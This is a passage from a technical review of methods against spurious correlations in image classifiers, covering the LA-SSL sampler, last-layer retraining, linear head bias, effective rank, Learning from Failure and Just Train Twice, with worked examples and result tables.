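1. In each epoch, measure the similarity between the two views of every training image.
2. Update a moving average $s_i$ of this similarity for image $i$. If the average keeps 90% of its old value, for instance, an old average of 0.50 and a new similarity of 0.70 give 0.52.
3. Set a threshold $s^*$ at a low percentile of the averages.
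4. Give each image the weight $h(s_i)=\max\{0,\ s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\}$, where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the method favours slow images.
5. Draw image $i$ with probability $\pi_i=h(s_i)/\sum_j h(s_j)$ until the next update.

Sampling is uniform during a warm-up period because early similarities are mostly random. The table shows the calculation for five images with $s^*=0.50$ and $\gamma=10$, the value used in the experiments.

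| Average similarity | Calculation | Weight | Sampling probability |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.48 | 0.50 + 0.20 | 0.70 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 − 0 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.52 | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 0.54 | 0.50 − 0.40 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 − 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

This is a drastic form of resampling. With $\gamma=10$, an image whose average is more than 10% above the threshold is not sampled until the next update. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, updates came every 20 epochs. A gentler setting, $\gamma=5$, worked worse on CelebA, and the choice of percentile made little difference.

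The method uses a moving average because a single measurement depends heavily on the random crops. When Jiang and colleagues gave more weight to images with a high contrastive loss, accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 fell from 47.3% to 46.5%. They suspected that the random augmentations were part of the cause. *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (2022) later found that averaging the loss over epochs identified more images from rare classes than the raw loss did.

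### Results with different training methods

Zhu and colleagues applied the sampler to four self-supervised methods. The table gives accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 test images without the spurious correlation, at four levels of alignment in the training data.

| Method | Sampling | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO | Uniform | 52.79% | 42.40% | 36.09% | 30.33% |
| | LA-SSL | 54.73% | 44.93% | 38.78% | 32.85% |
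| Barlow Twins | Uniform | 47.80% | 37.66% | 30.43% | 22.11% |
| | LA-SSL | 51.45% | 40.98% | 34.29% | 25.08% |
| SimCLR | Uniform | 44.08% | 36.60% | 29.74% | 22.99% |
| | LA-SSL | 48.02% | 40.49% | 31.55% | 24.17% |
| SimSiam | Uniform | 21.17% | 17.72% | 15.52% | 13.49% |
| | LA-SSL | 24.01% | 19.38% | 16.54% | 14.73% |

The sampler helped in all 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, while implicit feature modification added at most 1.3 points to SimCLR at 95% alignment. The training method mattered more than the sampling, since DINO with uniform sampling beat SimCLR with LA-SSL at every level.

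This comparison is not enough to conclude that DINO resists spurious correlations and SimSiam does not. It includes no encoders trained on data without the correlation, so SimSiam's 21% may reflect a poor encoder. Zhu and colleagues also trained the linear probe on the same biased images as the encoder, so a low score could mean either that the representation lacks information about the object or that the probe learned to rely on the damage.

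The gains on real photographs were small. On CelebA, recall for blond men (the share of them that the classifier found) rose from 37.22% to 38.88%, a difference of three men. Recall for blond women rose from 88.66% to 90.00%. How the probe is trained seems to matter far more. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a probe on groups of equal size and obtained 76.7% on the worst CelebA group with an ordinary SimCLR encoder.

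The medical test used 228,905 chest X-rays, and the task was to recognise those with no abnormal findings. These are less common among older patients, here those over about 90. For this group, the sampler raised recall from 31.6% to 34.8% and precision from 37.4% to 40.0%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random clear X-ray above a random abnormal one, rose from 73.8% to 74.9% for older patients and from 82.3% to 83.5% for younger ones. By this measure, the sampler improved the encoder but did not narrow the gap between the groups.

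### The comparison with supervised debiasing

Zhu and colleagues say that LA-SSL with a simple probe does better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 than existing supervised methods for removing spurious correlations. They compare it with only one such method, just train twice (JTT), which trains a classifier and then trains another with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. They list JTT's accuracies as 24.73%, 26.90%, 33.40% and 42.20% for alignment levels from 95% to 99.5%, which would mean JTT improves as the spurious correlation gets stronger. The same four numbers appear in the opposite order in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022), which also reports results for several stronger methods.

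| Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard supervised training | 39.42% | 30.06% | 25.82% | 23.08% |
| JTT | 42.20% | 33.40% | 26.90% | 24.73% |
| Learning from failure | 50.27% | 39.91% | 33.07% | 28.57% |
| Disentangled feature augmentation | 51.13% | 41.78% | 36.49% | 29.95% |
| Logit correction | 54.55% | 47.81% | 37.34% | 34.56% |
| SimCLR with LA-SSL | 48.02% | 40.49% | 31.55% | 24.17% |
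| DINO with LA-SSL | 54.73% | 44.93% | 38.78% | 32.85% |

With the results in the right order, SimCLR with LA-SSL beats JTT at three levels and is slightly behind at 99.5%. Learning from failure beats SimCLR with LA-SSL at three of the four levels, and the next two methods in the table beat it at all four. DINO with LA-SSL does better, beating every supervised method except logit correction, which it roughly matches. Even this comparison is loose, because the supervised methods used ResNet-18 and Zhu and colleagues' SimCLR used the larger ResNet-50.

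The claim does not hold on CelebA. LA-SSL's accuracy on blond men is 38.9%, below the worst-group accuracy that the logit-correction paper reports for standard supervised training (46.9%) and well below the one it reports for JTT (81.5%).

### Which images the sampler repeats

An encoder may be slow to match two views of an image because the image is blurred, badly cropped or complicated, not because it conflicts with a spurious correlation. The best evidence that the sampler finds the conflicting images comes from CelebA, where the sampler gave blond men a higher median sampling probability than blond women, both with SimCLR and with a masked autoencoder.

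When conflicting images are very rare, however, the sampler also repeats many bias-aligned ones. At 99.5% alignment, the Corrupted CIFAR-10 training set has 45,060 images, of which 228 received random damage. Zhu and colleagues set the percentile to 0.01, which appears to mean the slowest 1%, or about 450 images. Even if all 228 were among them, about half of the 450 would still be bias-aligned. This may be one reason the gain for SimCLR shrinks from 3.9 points at 95% alignment to 1.2 at 99.5%.

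Repeating conflicting images may not explain the whole gain either, since upsampling with true group labels worked so badly for Hamidieh and colleagues on Spurious CIFAR-10. LA-SSL may partly work by giving more weight to hard images of any kind, as SDCLR seems to do on balanced data. Running the sampler on images without a spurious correlation would help settle this, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test.

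A 2026 experiment by Laitenberger and colleagues gives further reason for caution about the hardest images. Generating variants of the most isolated images in the representation gave an average of 34.3% over seven tasks, slightly below the 35.5% for randomly chosen images. Using the images with the highest contrastive loss gave 39.7%, no better than adding nothing. Selections that left out the extremes reached about 42%, whether they started at the 1st or the 75th percentile of isolation. Avoiding artefacts and failed crops may therefore have mattered more than finding rare images, although these selections also favoured images that differed from one another. The experiment is only indirect evidence about LA-SSL because it added generated variants instead of repeating originals.

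In supervised learning, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, report that widely used scores of an example's difficulty depend largely on its spurious features and are poor measures of how hard the target attribute is to recognise. These scores help find bias-conflicting images but are poorly suited to choosing the most informative of them. Fazla and Hashemi therefore score the difficulty of the spurious features and of the target attribute separately. They report that standard training on as little as 10% of the data, chosen this way, outperforms leading debiasing methods.

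Qiang and colleagues object more broadly to methods that reweight individual examples, and name Zhu and colleagues' method as one of them. They argue that because spurious correlations are only partly observable, excluding or down-weighting suspicious examples cannot ensure that the features learned from the rest are reliable.

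## The classifier on top and whether the missing feature is absent or unused

A linear probe may mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird for two reasons. The encoder may have left the bird's features out of the representation, in which case no new probe can recover them and the encoder or its training has to change. Or the representation may contain those features but the probe gives more weight to the background, in which case training a new probe is enough. Training a new probe takes minutes, so it is worth checking which case applies.

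### Retraining the last layer

For supervised networks, the feature is often present but unused, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, works as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out images with group labels, and drop images at random until every group is as small as the smallest.
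4. Compute their representations, rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and train a new linear classifier with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, step 4 has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

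Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are close to those of GroupDRO (91.4% and 88.9%), which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell by about four points on both datasets because the shortcut helps on the common groups.

Another test removes the background instead of retraining anything. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images. It scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when the same test birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

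The choice of images for retraining also matters. When the team retrained the last layer on images that the encoder had already trained on, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they kept all blond men out of the encoder's training and used them only to retrain the last layer. A network represents the few blond men it has trained on differently from new ones, so a classifier fitted to the familiar images works poorly on new ones.

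In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that retrain the whole network produce better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over standard training. GroupDRO's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from how it weights features in the last layer.

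Retraining only the last layer has limits. On a five-class Colored MNIST with 99.5% alignment, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%, but a network trained without the spurious correlation reached 94.5%. The original classifier had left some information about the digits unused, and some was probably missing from the features. The last layer also accounts for only part of texture bias. Retraining that layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

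In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They conclude that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### The part played by pretraining

Most of these image networks had been trained on ImageNet before being trained on the benchmark, so they may have learned about birds from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out one stage of training at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

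| Encoder's training | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, retrained | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The benchmark only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

The Waterbirds result depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, which were too few for the network to learn the birds from random weights, and training the last layer on balanced data could not make up for that. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, the network learned hair colour without pretraining, despite the spurious correlation. The claim that standard training learns the needed features is therefore well supported on CelebA but much less so on Waterbirds.

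Izmailov and colleagues reached 94% on the worst Waterbirds group with a larger network that had not been trained on Waterbirds. It had been pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, whose classes included many of the same bird species. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still starts from a pretrained ResNet-50 on its image datasets, including Waterbirds, and cites earlier practice as the reason.

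### Balanced probes on self-supervised encoders

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that, unlike in supervised learning, training the final layer on groups of equal size is not enough for self-supervised encoders. Their encoders still showed a gap between average and worst-group accuracy after they trained the probe this way. But their encoders had no pretraining, and without it last-layer retraining also failed on Waterbirds.

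Their own supervised baseline allows a fairer comparison. In the table, the gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | SimSiam average | SimSiam worst group | Gap | Supervised average | Supervised worst group | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 81.9% | 77.5% | 4.4 | 91.9% | 81.7% | 10.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 82.1% | 80.7% | 1.4 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 3.5 |
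| MetaShift | 55.8% | 42.3% | 13.5 | 89.8% | 83.5% | 6.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 43.4% | 31.7 | 89.9% | 79.6% | 10.3 |
| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 48.3% | 2.4 | 67.9% | 41.1% | 26.8 |

The supervised encoder had the larger gap on three of the five datasets. On Waterbirds, where SimSiam's accuracy was close to chance even on average, the bird's features seem to be absent, most likely because there was too little data.

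The other two datasets support the claim better. On Spurious CIFAR-10, SimSiam recognised most objects but still did badly on the worst group, and a balanced probe did not fix this. The evidence from MetaShift is less clear, because SimSiam's average was again poor. The supervised network's 89.8% there is also surprisingly high for training from scratch on such a small dataset, so it may have started with better initial weights.

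Most of the supposed difference between self-supervised and supervised encoders disappears with ImageNet pretraining. On the worst Waterbirds group, linear probes on SimCLR and SimSiam encoders scored about 79%, compared with 84.3% for a supervised encoder. On CelebA, SimCLR scored 87.2% and SimSiam 84.4%, both better than the supervised encoder's 79.4%. Izmailov and colleagues also found DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins highly competitive with supervised pretraining, though they fine-tuned each network on labelled data before retraining its last layer.

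Even a balanced probe can understate what a representation contains. Using the same frozen SimSiam encoder for CelebA, Hamidieh and colleagues got 66.1% on the worst group from an unpenalised probe and 77.5% from one with the kind of penalty Kirichenko and colleagues used. A low score from a single probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### Separating the bias of the probe from the encoder's

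Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, proposed a way to measure the two possibilities separately. They train an encoder $f$ on data with a spurious correlation and freeze it. They then train one linear classifier, $c_i$, on the same kind of data and another, $c_o$, on a small amount of shifted data where the correlation no longer holds. The difference in their accuracy on shifted test data is the *linear head bias*:

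$$b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i).$$

A large $b$ means the representation held useful features the first classifier didn't use. If both classifiers do badly, the features are missing or hard to read linearly.

Two of their datasets are artificial. MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane, and CdSprites shows simple shapes in different colours. In training, the digit always matched the photograph and the colour always matched the shape, so there were no bias-conflicting examples. The other two are Camelyon17, tissue scans from different hospitals used to detect breast cancer, and FMoW, satellite images of buildings and land use from different continents. The table averages over three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and up to four autoencoders. The FMoW scores are worst-group accuracies.

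| Test on shifted data | Probe's training data | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | Original | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| | Shifted | 86.1% | 79.9% | 51.5% |
| CdSprites, shape | Original | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| | Shifted | 82.7% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Original | 81.0% | 55.2% | 79.4% |
| | Shifted | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
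| FMoW | Original | 22.3% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| | Shifted | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |

With a probe trained on the original data, all three kinds of encoder scored at chance on the artificial datasets. The new probe shows that they failed for different reasons. The self-supervised encoders had recorded both the photograph and the shape, while the supervised one had recorded almost nothing about the photograph. Hamidieh and colleagues concluded the reverse.

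The perfect correlation accounts for much of this contrast. Kirichenko and colleagues built similar images of digits and photographs. They could decode the photograph from supervised networks with high accuracy when the two were aligned in 95% or 99% of images, and decoding failed only at 100%. Shi and colleagues found that supervised and self-supervised encoders did about equally well on CdSprites when the correlation was weaker.

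On the real images, self-supervised training scored three points higher than supervised training on Camelyon17 and six points lower on FMoW. The team then resampled both datasets so that hospital or continent perfectly predicted the label. On the resampled Camelyon17, self-supervised encoders scored 80.9% and supervised ones 73.4%; on the resampled FMoW, they scored 26.9% and 25.7%. Autoencoders did best on the resampled Camelyon17, with 83.1%, and worst on the resampled FMoW. The linear head bias is harder to interpret on these datasets because the new probe also learns from images of the new hospital or period. Some of its advantage may come from adapting to different equipment, which is unrelated to a shortcut.

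Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson and colleagues reached more pessimistic conclusions about contrastive learning because they ignored the probe's bias. That does not explain the Trifeature experiments. The features there varied independently, so the probe had no spurious correlation to follow, and its errors on shape had to come from the representation. Evidently, a feature can be missing from a contrastive encoder's representation, or present but unused by the probe.

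### Why a probe learns the shortcut first

Suppose $n$ images have representations with $d$ numbers each. Put them in the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and let $\theta$ be the probe's weights, $y$ the labels (0 or 1) and $\hat y$ the predicted probabilities. The gradient of the usual classification loss is $\Phi^\top(\hat y-y)$. Zhu and colleagues rewrite it using the singular value decomposition $\Phi=USV^\top$:

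$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}=VSU^\top(\hat y-y).$$

Each column $v_i$ of $V$ is a direction in the representation. The matching column $u_i$ of $U$ records where each image lies along it, and the singular value $\sigma_i$, on the diagonal of $S$, measures how much the images vary in that direction overall. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights along $v_i$ by

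$$-\eta\,\sigma_i\,u_i^\top(\hat y-y).$$

Changing the weights along $v_i$ changes the scores by another factor of $\sigma_i$, so a direction with three times the singular value of another corrects the scores nine times as fast if both match the remaining errors equally well.

As an example, take 100 images with label $y=1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds. The bird feature equals $y$. The background feature is $3y$ for the 95 bias-aligned images and $-3y$ for the 5 bias-conflicting ones. To keep the arithmetic exact, use squared error, $\tfrac12\lVert\Phi\theta-y\rVert^2$, in place of the classification loss. Then

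$$\Phi^\top\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}900&270\\270&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_1=31.3,\quad\sigma_2=4.2.$$

The first direction is mostly background, $v_1=(0.96,0.29)$, and the second is mostly bird, $v_2=(-0.29,0.96)$. The best weights, (0, 1), ignore the background and classify every image correctly. The table shows how gradient descent approaches them, starting from zero with a step size of 0.001. The last two columns give the score multiplied by the correct label, so a negative number is an error.

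| Steps | Background weight | Bird weight | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After one step, the probe classifies 95% of the images correctly but gets all the conflicting ones wrong. It takes about 32 steps to get those right, so stopping early would leave the shortcut in place. A penalty on large weights could also leave it in place, because even a small weight on the background feature changes the score a lot.

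If the data are balanced instead, with 50 aligned and 50 conflicting images, the background feature is as large as before but no longer correlates with the labels, so its part of the first gradient is exactly zero. After one step the weights are (0, 0.1) and the probe classifies every image correctly. A large singular value is therefore not harmful by itself. The probe learns a shortcut quickly when the feature is both large and correlated with the labels, and last-layer retraining on balanced data removes the correlation.

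### Effective rank

Several researchers use the singular values to describe the representation as a whole. The *effective rank*, as Park and colleagues define it, is the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum:

$$\rho(\Phi)=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i,\qquad \bar\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

It is highest when all the singular values are equal and falls to zero when a single direction accounts for everything.

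Park and colleagues trained classifiers on Colored MNIST and found that effective rank fell as the share of bias-aligned images rose. The largest singular values were similar to or larger than those of an unbiased network, but the rest decayed much faster. Rank also fell on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern without labels. SimCLR's singular values on Corrupted CIFAR-10 decayed faster at 99.5% alignment than at 95%. Their sampler, which repeats images the model learns slowly, slowed the decay.

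It is tempting to conclude that a spurious correlation makes the encoder discard features. However, correlated data lower the effective rank even if the encoder does not change. In the two-feature example, the encoder always records the background as ±3 and the bird as ±1, and only the mix of images varies:

| Bias-aligned images | Effective rank |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 99.5% | 0.17 |

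The bird can be read perfectly in every row, so nothing is missing here. Zhu and colleagues computed their singular values on the training images, whose correlation differed between the two settings, and that difference may explain at least part of the faster decay. Computing the values for both encoders on one balanced set of images would separate the effect of the encoder from that of the images.

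A reconstruction test by Park and colleagues also shows that a biased representation may still contain the target. They froze an encoder trained on Colored MNIST with 95% alignment and trained a decoder to rebuild bias-conflicting images from its output. The decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour well. The digits blurred and turned into the ones that usually had that colour only when they had deliberately reduced the representation's rank during training. Forcing the rank down can thus destroy a feature, but a low-rank representation has not necessarily lost one, and raising the rank would not necessarily restore a lost feature. Effective rank also does not distinguish useful directions from noise.

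### Probes on newer encoders

The experiments on retraining and shifted probes date from 2022 and mostly used convolutional networks. Work from 2025 and 2026 revisits what the probe should take as input, including for larger self-supervised transformers.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) changes the singular values directly. *Standardising* gives each feature the same variance, as deep feature reweighting already does. *Whitening* also removes the correlations between features, so that all directions have the same singular value. In the example with 95 aligned images, one step on standardised features would give aligned images a score of 0.19 and conflicting ones 0.01, so the conflicting images would barely be classified correctly. With whitened features, both would score 0.10. But whitening also enlarges directions that contain little besides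 noise.

The study tested whitening on several networks, including a DINO vision transformer. Whitening had no clear advantage over standardising for that encoder on CelebA, but it did in most other comparisons. It also improved unbiased accuracy on Waterbirds when combined with either deep feature reweighting or *automatic feature reweighting*, but slightly lowered it on CelebA when combined with the automatic variant. That variant gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss, so it doesn't need a balanced set. If rescaling a frozen representation improves a probe, the representation already contained some of the information the probe was missing.

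Another option is to change the image that the encoder receives. *$A^2$* uses the attention of a small DINOv2 model to choose a crop, which the largest DINOv2 model then encodes. This raised worst-group accuracy on three of five benchmarks compared with a probe on the whole image. Average accuracy also rose on three and fell by at most 1.7 points on the others. So scale alone had not made the whole-image probe as robust as it could be. The result does not show whether the features were absent or unused, because a crop both removes the background and shows the object in more detail.

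Last-layer retraining is based on the assumption that the representation just before the classifier contains everything useful, but *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers often work far better on shifted data. Even without any training on the shifted data, probes on those layers often did about as well as a last layer retrained on it. One possible reason is that supervised training pulls the images of each class towards a single point in the final representation, which erases differences within the class. Therefore, even if a balanced probe on the final representation doesn't detect a target feature, the feature may still be available a few layers earlier.

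## Learning from the errors of a deliberately biased classifier

Retraining the last layer on balanced data requires group labels for at least a few hundred images. Without those labels, a classifier that follows the shortcut can help find the bias-conflicting images, because the training images it gets wrong are often the ones that go against the spurious correlation. *Learning from failure* (LfF), introduced by Nam and colleagues in 2020, trains one network to be as biased as possible and uses its errors to decide which images a second network should concentrate on. The method needs labels for the target attribute but not for the bias attribute. Researchers have since extended the idea to encoders trained without any labels, but the methods below all train supervised classifiers.

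### When a spurious correlation does harm

Nam and colleagues first tested whether every spurious correlation misleads a network. They trained networks on data in which 99% of images were bias-aligned, then swapped the roles of the two attributes and trained again. The table compares the networks' unbiased accuracy with that of networks trained on data without the correlation.

| Dataset | Target attribute | Bias attribute | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
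|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation between digit and colour is equally strong in both cases, but it harmed only the network that had to learn digits. Nam and colleagues conclude that a bias attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target attribute. This fits the finding that a probe can decode colour fairly well even from an untrained network. But they had no separate measure of how easy an attribute is to learn, so calling one "easier" comes close to saying only that the network ended up using it.

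On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard training fell from 35.4% with the mildest damage to 22.7% with the most severe. Severe damage makes the shortcut more obvious but also hides the object, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. On Colored MNIST, making the ten colours more or less distinct changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

They also observed that when the target was the digit, the loss on bias-aligned images soon fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first, and began to fall only once the network had fitted the aligned ones. When the target was colour, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. Similarly, networks trained on partly wrong labels fit the correctly labelled images before they memorise the rest.

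The reason for this order was an open question in 2021. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for one simplified setting, named after the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

### Training the two networks

Each step of LfF runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours images it already classifies well.
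3. Compare the two networks' losses on each image to get a weight for that image.
4. Update the debiased network with the usual classification loss, multiplied by these weights.

After training, one keeps only the debiased network. The loss for the biased network is *generalised cross-entropy*:

$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

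Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right label, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. $q$ controls how strongly the loss amplifies the bias, and as $q$ approaches 0 the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Nam and colleagues used $q=0.7$ throughout. With this value, the loss multiplies the usual gradient by 0.93 when the biased network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and by 0.20 when it gives 0.1.

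The usual gradient is itself larger for images that the network gets wrong, since its size with respect to the score of the correct label is $1-p_y$. The table combines the two effects.

| Probability of the right label | Pull under cross-entropy | Multiplier | Pull under generalised cross-entropy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
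| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With cross-entropy, an image whose correct class is given a probability of 0.01 has about ten times as much influence on training as one given 0.9, but with generalised cross-entropy it has less than half as much. Training therefore does little to correct the biased network's worst mistakes, which early on are mostly on bias-conflicting images.

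The weight for the debiased network is the *relative difficulty* of the image:

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the debiased one. Suppose the biased network gives the right label of an aligned image a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network gives it 0.7. The losses are 0.010 and 0.357, so the weight is 0.03. For a conflicting image with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20 and the weight is 0.71.

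With 99 such aligned images for every conflicting one, the conflicting image's share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 21%. The formula has no setting to tune, although Nam and colleagues use a moving average of each image's loss to keep the weights stable.

### Results of learning from failure

The table gives unbiased accuracy at four levels of alignment. GroupDRO, unlike LfF, uses group labels for the whole training set.

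| Dataset | Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colored MNIST | Standard training | 77.63% | 62.29% | 50.34% | 35.34% |
| | LfF | 85.39% | 80.48% | 74.01% | 63.39% |
| | GroupDRO | 84.50% | 76.30% | 71.33% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 45.24% | 30.21% | 22.72% | 17.93% |
| | LfF | 59.95% | 49.43% | 41.37% | 31.66% |
| | GroupDRO | 53.15% | 40.19% | 32.11% | 29.26% |

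LfF beat GroupDRO in all eight comparisons, perhaps partly because GroupDRO optimizes worst-group accuracy rather than average accuracy over groups. However, at 99.5% alignment, LfF closed only 46% of the gap between standard training and training on uncorrelated data for Colored MNIST, and only 22% for Corrupted CIFAR-10.

On CelebA, LfF raised unbiased accuracy for hair colour from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to GroupDRO's 85.4%. On the bias-conflicting portraits alone, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. For heavy make-up, another attribute correlated with gender, accuracy on the bias-conflicting portraits rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%, which is still worse than guessing.

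Nam and colleagues also built *biased action recognition* (BAR), a dataset of real photographs that pairs six actions with typical places: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and pole vaulting against the sky. Crowd workers sorted the pictures so that the 1,941 training images show these pairs and the 654 test images show the same actions elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% with standard training to 63.0% with LfF, and accuracy rose for every action.

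LfF relies on finding bias-conflicting images, yet it helps on BAR, whose training set should contain hardly any. Nam and colleagues attribute this gain to training on relatively hard images. Some of LfF's benefit on other datasets may therefore also come from giving more weight to hard images of any kind.

The generalised loss was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the debiased network scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST at 99% alignment, compared with 50.3% for standard training and 74.0% for the full method. The corresponding scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 were 25.2%, 22.7% and 41.4%. An ordinary network learns some of the digits as well as the colours and classifies about half of the bias-conflicting Colored MNIST images correctly, so its errors are a poor guide to which images conflict. The network trained with the generalised loss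 had close to chance accuracy on those images.

Nam and colleagues also kept the biased network but replaced the weights with RUBi, a rule from visual question answering that uses the biased network's predictions to mask those of the second network. This version scored only 52.4%. They concluded that reweighting generally works better than changing predictions directly, but later work on logit correction calls this into question.

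### Just train twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped both the special loss and the joint training. Their method, JTT, works in two stages:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the *error set*.
3. Repeat each of these examples a fixed number of times in the training set.
4. Train a new network in the standard way on the enlarged set.

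Stopping early matters because a network trained for long enough fits every training example, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes over the data worked well, and better than stopping much earlier or later. Early stopping may also explain why ordinary cross-entropy can work here when it failed in LfF, where the biased network keeps training alongside the debiased one.

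The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and two text datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the shortcut for "contradicts". The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
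|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and GroupDRO, but it lowered average accuracy by about four points. The CivilComments result is weak evidence about spurious correlations, since just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as GroupDRO on that dataset.

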